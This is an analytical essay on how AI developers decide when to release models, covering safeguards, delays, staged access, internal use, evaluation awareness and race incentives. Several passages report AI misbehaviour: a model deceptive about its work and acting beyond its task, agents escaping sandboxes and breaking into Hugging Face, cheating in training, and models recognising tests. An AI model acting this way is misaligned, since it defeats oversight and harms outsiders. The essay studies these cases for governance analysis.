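In May 2025, Anthropic was in much the same position as the company with nine days left. Its new model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better than its predecessor on some tests related to chemical and biological weapons. Some outside testers said it performed differently from any model they had seen. Anthropic's framework required stronger safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use such weapons, but the company did not yet know whether Claude Opus 4 could.

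Anthropic launched the model with the stronger safeguards anyway. They included classifiers that block harmful exchanges about biological weapons and measures to prevent theft of the weights, such as limits on how quickly data can leave the company's systems. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had made this choice in advance. After launching its previous model, which had shown some improvement on the weapons-related tests, it decided to apply the safeguards to its next most advanced model whether or not it had established that they were needed. It wanted to have them ready before they were required and to get practice running them.

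Deciding early was useful here because filters take time to build and test, which has little to do with anyone's state of mind. A company that first thinks of them in launch week may have to choose between waiting and launching without them. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 at its own developer conference, in the same week as Google's, and did not have to postpone. The case shows that Anthropic planned ahead, but it doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if the safeguards had not been ready.

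A post called *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of changing an earlier promise before it activated the safeguards. One commenter asked whether Anthropic had technically broken the promise, since the company said it hadn't determined whether the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic says it may return to the weaker safeguards if it finds the model is below the threshold. Treating a model as dangerous "provisionally" is cautious, but it also lets a company postpone other obligations that depend on a firm answer.

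In August 2026, OpenAI delayed the release of a model called Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, says the company concluded the night before that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. A model has such capabilities if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, as its framework required.

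Further tests convinced OpenAI that Astra did meet the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, just under four weeks after the first warning, and announced the release in its *Safety overview* (2026).

This is probably the best public evidence that an if-then commitment can slow a frontier developer down, but it is limited. Axios noted that the original release date was unclear, so outsiders can't tell how long the rule delayed the release. OpenAI also decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough.

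In both cases the company acted because it could not rule out the danger. NASA, by contrast, had expected Thiokol's engineers to prove the danger was real. A framework that treats doubt as a reason for safeguards makes an ambiguous result less useful to someone who wants to launch, though they can still argue that the doubt is too small to count.

### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and could have announced it at its developer conference on September 29. The day before the conference, it said the model would not come out as planned. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company's researchers had raised concerns, and quoted Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

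*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes Jain's interview with the Wall Street Journal. Astra did not follow instructions closely enough, was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, and took actions outside its assigned task without asking permission. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI had promised to treat these kinds of behavior as reasons to block a launch. That promise may have worked sixteen months later, but neither report says it was the reason for the decision.

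OpenAI also had less to gain from launching than usual, because GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than four weeks and customers already had a new flagship model. Much of the pressure was also toward caution. OpenAI had recently disclosed that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorization, and had paused training of its most advanced models. Altman was publicly calling for the industry to slow down, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Launching a deceptive model that week would have made OpenAI look terrible, so its decision may have reflected good judgment, concern for public relations, or both.

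Pressure toward caution can also come from governments. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer. A delay made in response to such a request should not be counted as a sign of calm deliberation.

Two other well-known examples of restraint involved releases with unusual dangers. In summer 2025, OpenAI twice delayed a model whose weights it planned to publish. The second delay was to run more safety tests, because OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were published. In 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, which was exceptionally good at finding security flaws, only to selected organizations. Both companies gave up some early users, but we can't learn much from either decision about how they handle ordinary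 launches.

OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17. For this model there is a dated account of part of the testing, which is rare. SecureBio (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, an outside assessment of biological risks, gives these dates:

- October 26: SecureBio received access to the model.
- October 30: It sent OpenAI its preliminary findings.
- November 6: It received updated versions intended for launch.
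- November 13: It delivered its final report, four days before the release.

SecureBio found that an early version of OpenAI's model rarely refused requests about evading screening when its separate biological filters were switched off. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Versions with full safeguards had always refused these requests, so the gap might never have affected ordinary users, but fixing it gave the model a second safeguard.

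Testers can find a real problem in four days, and a developer can fix it before launch, which counts against treating every short test as a formality. However, SecureBio was running benchmarks and checking refusals, and a laboratory study would have taken more than three weeks.

### Pressure without a proven mistake

The table puts the same questions to six of these decisions. "None known" means only that the accounts above don't mention any.

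| Release | Date or plan | Rival in view | Testing | Objections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Fixed in advance | Google's conference the next day | One week | Staff complained about the time | Launched on time |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | None known | None known | Good results, but no test for sycophancy | Some testers were uneasy | Withdrawn within days |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Developer conference | Google's conference that week | Unfinished on the key question | None known | Launched with stronger safeguards |
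| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Reportedly moved forward | Gemini 3 | No reported cut | Some staff reportedly wanted more time | Launched |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Unclear | None known | Extended | None known | Delayed for safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | October | None known | No reported cut | Researchers raised concerns | Held back |

None of these six cases has strong evidence of both pressure and a wrong decision, and an advocate of precommitment would want at least one that does. Launching the sycophantic update is the only one of these decisions that a company has called a mistake, but there is little evidence of pressure in that case. The best evidence of a rushed schedule comes from GPT-4o's original launch, but nobody has shown that the decision to launch was wrong.

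Good outcomes don't show that the companies decided well. A rushed decision can be reckless and still turn out fine, as most unstable airline landings do. If a hurried test has a 10% chance of missing a serious problem, and one model in 20 has such a problem, the company would expect to miss one in about 200 launches. At that rate, six launches would almost certainly look fine.

The cases show that a launch date and a competitor don't by themselves determine what a company decides. Anthropic faced both when it launched Claude Opus 4 and still applied safeguards that it wasn't sure it needed. OpenAI overrode its testers' unease in April 2025 but acted on its researchers' concerns in September 2026. Companies may have been more cautious in some cases because waiting had few drawbacks, safeguards were ready or the public was watching. Any of these could matter as much as how calm the executives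 were.

### Which decisions become public

These cases are not a fair sample of AI releases, because employees seldom leak information about tests that went smoothly, and journalists don't write stories about a company quietly waiting two weeks before announcing a date. Suppose a company makes 100 releases and rushes 20 of them. If half of the rushed releases become public controversies but only 5% of the others attract any detailed account, outsiders will hear about ten rushed releases and four ordinary ones. They might conclude that the company rushes 71% of its releases, when the true figure is 20%.

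Lawsuits add to this bias because each side looks for evidence that damages the other. In Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, the company's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, testified under oath about Sam Altman. She said he had falsely told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the company's deployment safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

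Testimony under oath is better evidence than an anonymous quotation. But Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes Musk's lawyers using such testimony to attack Altman's credibility, in a suit over whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but the verdict doesn't establish whether Murati's account was accurate. Even if accurate, it would show someone avoiding a review, which people can do when their judgment is unimpaired. To prevent that, a release rule would need to make the review hard to skip.

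Companies create the opposite bias when they announce their own restraint. A public delay can make a developer look responsible, so the delays outsiders hear about may be the most flattering ones. The details are also hard to check. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but said outsiders need a way to find out how companies make such decisions. Jain's "bar" could have been a threshold OpenAI fixed months earlier or a judgment its leaders made that week.

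Most of the detailed evidence concerns OpenAI. It has had many well-known departures, a major lawsuit and constant press attention, so its problems are more likely to become public. Far fewer such accounts seem to have emerged from Google or Meta. Their launches may have been calmer, or their employees may have talked less.

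## How AI releases differ from one-shot launches

A mistaken AI release does less harm if the company can withdraw the model. NASA could not reverse the Challenger launch after liftoff, but when OpenAI saw that its GPT-4o update was producing flattering responses, it restored the previous version within days. Rules written for rocket launches may therefore be stricter than some AI decisions need.

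Companies make at least four kinds of decision about a model: whether to offer it through their own servers (a hosted model), publish its weights, use it internally, or continue training it. The table compares these decisions with a rocket launch.

| Decision | Can it be undone? | How soon does harm show? | How often does the decision recur? | Is there a natural deadline? | Who bears the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
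| Rocket launch | No | Usually within seconds or days | Nine times in 1985 for the shuttle | Yes, the launch window | Mainly the crew |
| Hosted model | The company can end access, but can't take back answers | Hours to months, and some misuse may never come to light | Every few weeks or months | No | Users and the public |
| Published weights | No | Possibly months, and the developer may not see it | With each published model | No | Mostly the public |
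| Internal use | The company can end access, but can't reverse effects on outsiders | Hours to months, depending on monitoring | With each new model, tool or permission | No | The company, and sometimes outsiders |
| Continued training | Mostly, by pausing or going back to a saved version | Often only when someone tests or uses the model | Continually | No | The company at first, then anyone the model affects |

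A rocket bound for the Moon has to launch when the Moon is in the right place, and a short delay can mean waiting weeks for the next window. AI companies choose their own release dates. A rival can make one date more attractive than another, but a company can postpone a release by three days without having to wait weeks for another chance.

### Staged access and withdrawal

Staged access means giving a model to a few people first and more people later. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to selected organizations on September 3, 2026, and promised it to paying users and developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of trusted testers got access to its strongest hacking abilities.

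Anthropic also varies access by type of user. From April, about 150 organizations had an early version of its Mythos model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026). In June the company released one new model in two forms: Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse and was for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. By November, organizations doing security or biomedical research could apply for the less restricted form of the latest version, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

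An early stage of a release mainly reveals common faults. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in one session out of 100,000. If 1,000 early users have ten sessions each, there is only about a 10% chance that any of them will see it. With a million users at the same rate of use, it would happen about 100 times. If the company chose its early users because it trusts them, their sessions also reveal little about what a malicious person would try.

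A company may have to withdraw a model after releasing it, and it can do so quickly. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9. On June 12, the US government ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using the model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government had learned of a way around the safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. It then trained a filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and restored access on July 1.

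That withdrawal may have been a mistake. Anthropic objected that the technique was narrow and that weaker models could find the same software flaws. If Anthropic was right, its customers lost the model for 19 days for little benefit. A company or government that can easily switch a model off may do it too readily.

Withdrawal also works only if someone notices the harm. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. And if a model has already taught someone how to make a weapon, that person will still know how after access ends.

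If a released model flatters users or writes careless code, the developer can reduce the harm by withdrawing it. This favors discretion over a fixed rule, as in the earlier numerical example. Withdrawing the model reduces the harm much less when the danger is that it gives advice on weapons.

Staging a release creates its own pressure, because people who have to wait complain. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that Astra's staged release frustrated users, and that Sam Altman apologized and promised broader access soon. A company therefore needs criteria for widening access as well as for the first release.

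### Published weights

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can copy them and run the model on their own computers. Those copies remain if the developer later takes the weights offline. The developer can't make users install a new filter, and users can train the model further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The developer often can't see what they are doing, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out.

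The Fable 5 case illustrates the difference. The report that alarmed the US government contained one attack demonstration, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce it, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, which publishes the weights of its Kimi models. The government got Fable 5 switched off by sending a letter, but it could not have recalled the copies of a published model that way.

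Publishing weights may still be justified. The private-governance framework concluded in April 2025 that the benefits of open-weight models probably outweighed their added risks. But models have since become much better at hacking, and a developer that publishes weights has to be right about what people will do with them for years, so waiting for better evidence is now more valuable. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model for the second time only a week before the planned launch and set no new date, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025).

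### Internal use and training

Companies often use their most advanced systems internally before they release them, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes, so a rule that applies only to launches may take effect too late. However, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, examined more than 20 legal texts and found that most used "deploy" in a way that could cover internal use.

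OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. In one test, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to post them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment so it could post them there. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other people had already used the method in their own entries, a trivial harm that OpenAI couldn't undo. The company paused internal access, turned the failures it had seen into new tests, added monitoring of whole sessions, and then restored limited access.

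A far more serious incident followed in July. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards, chiefly a research model it did not intend to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models escaped their isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Staff had noticed unauthorized internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was. An alert exposed the activity on July 19. A launch rule would not have applied because OpenAI was not planning to launch the models it was testing.

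According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models, and in May 2026 METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. We can't tell how common such incidents are without knowing how many tasks the agents performed. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that policymakers and the public see too little of how developers use AI internally to measure or govern the risks.

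Some of the trouble began in training, where elaborate cheating had become more frequent during a run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI noticed this only when it looked back after the incident. It reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had since paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it planned to release, and was holding back its largest planned run. OpenAI also explained that the "critical" threshold Astra reached requires stronger safeguards during development. An if-then commitment can therefore cover training too.

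### What repetition does to standards

Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within five months. At that pace, staff get regular practice with their rules, and a failure in one version can become a test for the next. Kahneman and Klein thought experts could develop reliable intuition only through practice with prompt, clear feedback. Frequent releases give staff such feedback on faults users notice quickly, but a weapon someone builds with a model's help might appear only several versions later.

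Frequent releases also let standards slip. Suppose a company allows each version to act without permission up to 5% more often than the last. No single increase would seem alarming, but after ten updates the rate could be 63% higher. If updates came as often as Fable's, ten would take about two years.

Some important changes don't involve a new model. On September 29, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to its safety documentation that covers "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. OpenAI described them as built on existing capabilities, but a model that works unattended has more opportunities to do harm than one that answers questions. A rule triggered only by new models would not have applied to this change.

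Safeguards can also loosen gradually. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 blocks more harmless requests than the old one, and the company plans to refine it to block fewer. OpenAI has also been adjusting its internal monitor to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Both changes may be improvements, since people learn to ignore a system that raises too many false alarms. But users complain when a filter blocks a harmless request and rarely when it lets a harmful one through, so most of the pressure is to loosen safeguards.

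People outside the companies may also be getting used to misbehaving models. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi praised OpenAI for pausing internal use but wrote, "We have become numb to all this." That is only one observer's impression, but the numbness it describes resembles the way NASA got used to damaged O-rings.

### Criteria for tests that models may recognize

Pilots can usually trust their speed display, but AI developers have less reliable measurements, partly because models may recognize a test and behave differently. In an automated audit, Anthropic found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a significant choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gave little indication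 of whether that awareness made the model behave better or worse.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect. Telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects.

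So a safety test can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. This problem is worst for models with published weights, because their developers cannot withdraw them if the test results turn out to be wrong. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two such models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also tell when someone is testing them.

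A measurable trigger is the hardest to reproduce of the five features compared across rockets, airliners and operating rooms. The others depend less on the tests. A company can give someone outside the launch team the authority to stop a release, and it can show every exception to people who will act on it. It can also base some criteria on facts that don't depend on how the model behaves, such as whether outside testers had the agreed three weeks or whether the monitoring system covers every server. It could also treat an unfinished study as a reason not to release, just as NASA treats a missing assurance as a reason not to launch.

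OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind for training and internal tests in August. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. They don't have to agree on how dangerous the model is. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. OpenAI did not report how often staff had paused anything.

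### Stop rules and standing limits

A fixed stop rule fits a decision that the company cannot reverse and makes at an identifiable moment. Publishing weights is the clearest example. Hosted models also need a stop rule for dangers that withdrawing the model can't undo, such as advice on weapons. The first internal use of a much more capable model and the start of a very large training run are easier to reverse, but someone can still check a list of conditions before each. Once training or internal use is under way, harm can spread before a committee can meet, so an emergency rule like the 30-minute limit makes sense.

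A standing limit on total change fits better for routine updates to hosted models, new tools and permissions for internal agents, and changes during training. In the example where each version acts without permission 5% more often than the last, a limit of 10% since the last full review would allow one update and block the second, which would bring the total to 10.25%. The company would also have to count loosened filters and added tools as changes, which requires judgment. As with NASA's erosion limits, reviewers would need to compare each version with the original.

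The company with nine days left could launch its hosted model on time with biology questions blocked for everyone except vetted researchers, and run the laboratory study while the block was in place. The researchers' experience wouldn't show what a malicious amateur could do, so the company would still need the study's results before lifting the block. If it wanted to publish the weights, it would have to finish the study first, because anyone who downloaded them could remove the block.

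## Impaired judgment and race incentives as separate reasons to commit

A company can guard against its own impaired judgment by binding itself, but countering a race incentive usually requires a rule that also binds its rivals. Two simple games show why.

### Two games

Suppose two developers each have a new model and must decide whether to release it now or wait for more tests. The table gives the value of each outcome to a developer in two games.

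| Outcome for the developer | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 6 | 6 |
| It releases alone | 5 | 8 |
| It waits alone | 4 | 1 |
| Both release | 3 | 3 |

In Game A, waiting is better whatever the rival does. It gives a developer 6 instead of 5 if the rival waits, and 4 instead of 3 if the rival releases. Two developers with sound judgment would both wait.

Now suppose launch pressure makes releasing look better by 2 than it is. Releasing alone seems worth 7 and releasing together seems worth 5, so both developers release and each gets 3. If a rule makes just one of them wait, that developer gets 4, even though its rival still releases. It therefore has no reason to delay adopting the rule until the rival agrees to one.

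If the rule relies on a penalty, the penalty has to exceed 1, because the bias of 2 exceeds waiting's real advantage of 1 by that amount. Planners with the projection bias described earlier could easily set it too low. With an α of 0.4, they would expect a bias of only 1.2 and think any penalty above 0.2 would be enough.

Game B is a prisoner's dilemma. Releasing is better whatever the rival does, yet both developers would be better off if both waited. Neither is making a mistake, so calm deliberation won't help. A rule that binds only one developer reduces its payoff from 3 to 1 and raises its rival's to 8, while a rule that binds both gives each of them 6. A penalty of more than 2 for releasing, applied to both developers, would make waiting the better choice for each.

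These payoffs leave out most of the harm to the public. Even in Game B, a developer that binds itself might make the public safer if one early release is less dangerous than two. It might also make the public less safe by letting a more careless rival take the lead.

Developers release models repeatedly, so they can also punish each other for releasing early. Suppose each promises to wait as long as the other does, and to release early forever after if the other breaks the promise. A developer that breaks it gets 8 once and 3 in every later round, instead of 6 each time. Keeping the promise is better if each round matters at least 40% as much as the one before it. If a developer can hide an early release for one extra round, the minimum rises to about 63%. The promise may fail altogether if a single early release brings a permanent lead.

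### Formal models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among *n* teams to build AI. Each team has an ability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* anywhere from 0 to 1, which is the probability that its AI will be safe if it wins. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival.

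In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. A small increase *x* in safety makes a victory more valuable by *x*, and the team wins 1/*n* of the time. But the increase also lowers its chance of winning by *x*/μ, and losing to an equally careful rival costs it *es*. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

*s* = μ/(*ne*),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1, two teams that consider a rival's safe victory half as good as their own choose complete safety. If they consider it as bad as a disaster, they choose 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. Four such teams choose 0.25.

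All these teams calculate correctly, as the developers in Game B do. But competitive arousal could make executives exaggerate how bad a rival's victory would be, which would raise *e*. They would then take the same risks as executives with good reason to fear the rival, and an outsider who saw only the release could not tell the two groups apart.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's abilities, because closely matched teams then cut safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager later showed in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that this information can also make the race safer, because teams that discover they are far apart have less reason to cut safety. In their model, making abilities public is usually safer than keeping them private, except when a tiny lead almost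 guarantees victory.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield listed five conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate. One is trust, and the other four correspond to the payoffs in Game B: more to gain if both are careful, less to gain by being careless alone, less to lose by being careful alone, and more to lose if both are careless.

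Dario Amodei (2026) hopes to change those payoffs without a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible companies attract better staff and other companies copy them. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In Game B, waiting would become the better choice if the gains in reputation and recruitment were worth more than 2 to a developer.

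The evidence for this is mainly Amodei's own account. He concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, but that being in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore encouraging others to race toward more powerful AI as well as toward better safety practices. He adds that Anthropic's own safety practices are still far from adequate.

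### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented case of a developer loosening a precommitment because of its rivals. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not build the safeguards in time.

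Anthropic's policy had always contained an escape clause, according to GovAI. In 2023, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, had a much weaker condition. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also press the US government to act. The clause was in a footnote, and many readers seem to have thought the commitment was unconditional.

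On February 24, 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 and dropped the pause commitment. It promised to maintain its existing safeguards whatever its rivals did, but turned several stricter measures, such as protecting model weights against hackers working for governments, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also began publishing regular risk reports and a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals.

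The policy now appears to be in its fifth revision since the start of the year, counting version 3.0. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, the company makes three promises that depend on competitors:

- If it has a clear lead in building a "highly capable" model, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as the lead lasts.
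- If every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case for its safety, Anthropic will match their level of protection and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will try hard to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" means able to automate or dramatically speed up AI research. The promises to delay apply when Anthropic has no close rival or when all its rivals are careful. They don't apply when several developers are closely matched and one is careless, which is when the incentive to race is strongest. If Anthropic then goes ahead largely because others pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve the risk report. Anthropic must also publish its reasoning about competitors.

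The old and new policies both depend on rivals, but their defaults differ. Anthropic used to start with strict future requirements and needed a reason to loosen them, whereas it now starts with weaker requirements and has to tighten them only if it has strong evidence about its competitors. That evidence will often be hard to get, because developers keep much of their work secret. The change resembles the reversed burden of proof before the Challenger launch, although Anthropic made it openly and without a launch deadline.

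### Karnofsky's case for the change

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite and had been pushing for it since February 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he warns that staff may try to satisfy a rigid commitment's wording instead of reducing the danger. He also worries that such a commitment can bind the company to measures that do little for safety.

Karnofsky's main example is protection against hackers working for governments. The old policy implied that Anthropic would need this protection for models that its leaders thought could plausibly arrive within two years. He saw no way to build it in that time without halting development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much. Staff knew how to work toward the safeguards Anthropic introduced in May 2025, but the next level seemed too remote to motivate them in the same way.

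He thinks commitments work best when they are difficult but achievable. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, because people across the company knew they had to meet that goal. A commenter on his post doubted that this was much of a success and estimated that someone could still get around any model's protections with about ten hours' work. The commenter said they had spent only about five hours thinking about the question.

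Non-binding goals can also produce results. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological weapons filters, almost three months ahead of schedule. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged its own success, and it had thought from the start that it would probably succeed.

Karnofsky's second argument is that a unilateral slowdown may not help. He thinks Anthropic could spend a long time unable to show that a model is safe or to persuade others that it is dangerous, as had already happened with biology. He expects that pausing on such inconclusive evidence would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff. He does not rule out a unilateral pause in other circumstances, but he doubts that anyone can specify those circumstances well enough in advance.

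He also reports that the commitment distorted Anthropic's risk assessments. If staff concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company would have had to pause or slow down, which he thought would benefit the public little. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments as a result. But he was defending the change, so he had a reason to emphasize the pressure.

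### Is today's race a prisoner's dilemma?

Karnofsky says today's race does not fit the prisoner's dilemma, because some companies close behind the leaders would see another company's pause as an opportunity, not a warning. A rival would also take advantage of a pause in Game B, so his objection is presumably also about what these companies prefer. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers both waiting to both releasing. A company that is trying to catch up, or doubts the danger, may not have that preference. If it values both waiting at 3 and both releasing at 5, it will reject a mutual rule, and someone with authority over it would have to impose one.

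Other people in the industry talk as if cooperation could work. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* quoted Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, saying that developers had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. Sam Altman said that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. Karnofsky, writing five months earlier, allowed that the situation could change.

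Public support for a mutual rule is weak evidence that a company would accept one, because the company gives up little by asking for it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that Anthropic thought the world should have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, while OpenAI said that no single company should decide the pace. Both positions are compatible with Game B, but a company might also take either one to look responsible while it waited for someone else to act.

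*Coordinated Pausing* proposes a scheme that offers a more concrete test of whether companies would cooperate. When a developer's model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses certain work. Other developers are told and pause related work too, and everyone resumes only after meeting safety thresholds. One version relies entirely on public pressure. In Game B, that version would work only if bad publicity from refusing to pause reduced a developer's payoff by more than 2.

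In November, Amodei proposed legislation to restrict how quickly companies can use new models to build better ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he recommended a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted a 14-day period, which he said it might lengthen. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) calls the 14-day period inadequate. Even over six generations of models, it would add only 12 weeks.

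The difference between the two periods is unusually good evidence of a race incentive. Amodei published both in the same essay, so a passing mood or a launch deadline can't easily explain why one is at least four times as long as the other. The Straits Times attributed the shorter wait to the pressure on AI companies to keep up with competitors and satisfy investors. But Amodei also described the shorter wait as an experiment and a small first step, so Anthropic may have started with it partly to learn how it would work.

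Anthropic's delay in training its next model also shows that a company can slow down somewhat on its own. The delay doesn't contradict Karnofsky's prediction that no frontier developer would slow significantly because of a policy like the old one, since the policy did not require it. In Game B, a developer must either wait or release, whereas a real company can wait for as long as it thinks it can tolerate the delay.

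### The critics' case

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave people the impression that it was binding itself in advance. The commenter who doubted the biological safeguards wrote that Anthropic employees had said so explicitly on more than a dozen occasions, and had told outsiders to hold the company to its thresholds. The policy did allow revisions, but the commenter recalled employees dismissing people who predicted that Anthropic would revise it to avoid a pause. On this view, the revision broke a promise. A company that has abandoned one commitment will also find it harder to make others believe the next.

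The commenter agreed with Karnofsky that the strictest security requirements were never achievable, and had told Anthropic employees so for years. This counts against the idea that a company will write sensible rules if it plans them calmly. Anthropic's planners seem to have underestimated either how hard the work was or how soon they would need to finish it.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who analyzed the revision for GovAI, also worried about the loss of the pause commitment. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since it will no longer face the embarrassment of breaking its word. A real pause could also have convinced governments that the danger was serious. Publishing a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then releasing the model anyway would have less effect. They worried that other companies would use Anthropic's decision as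 an excuse to weaken their own policies without becoming more transparent in return.

Their view became more favorable as they studied the policy. They considered three options:

1. Anthropic could keep the commitment and pause, probably falling behind.
2. It could keep the commitment and use the escape clause, which would give it a reason to argue that its own models added little risk.
3. It could drop the commitment, explain why and offer more transparency.

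They preferred the third, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely. They still wanted Anthropic to make more promises it could keep regardless of what rivals do, such as spending a minimum amount on safety or requiring its board to approve the most capable models. They also thought a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation.

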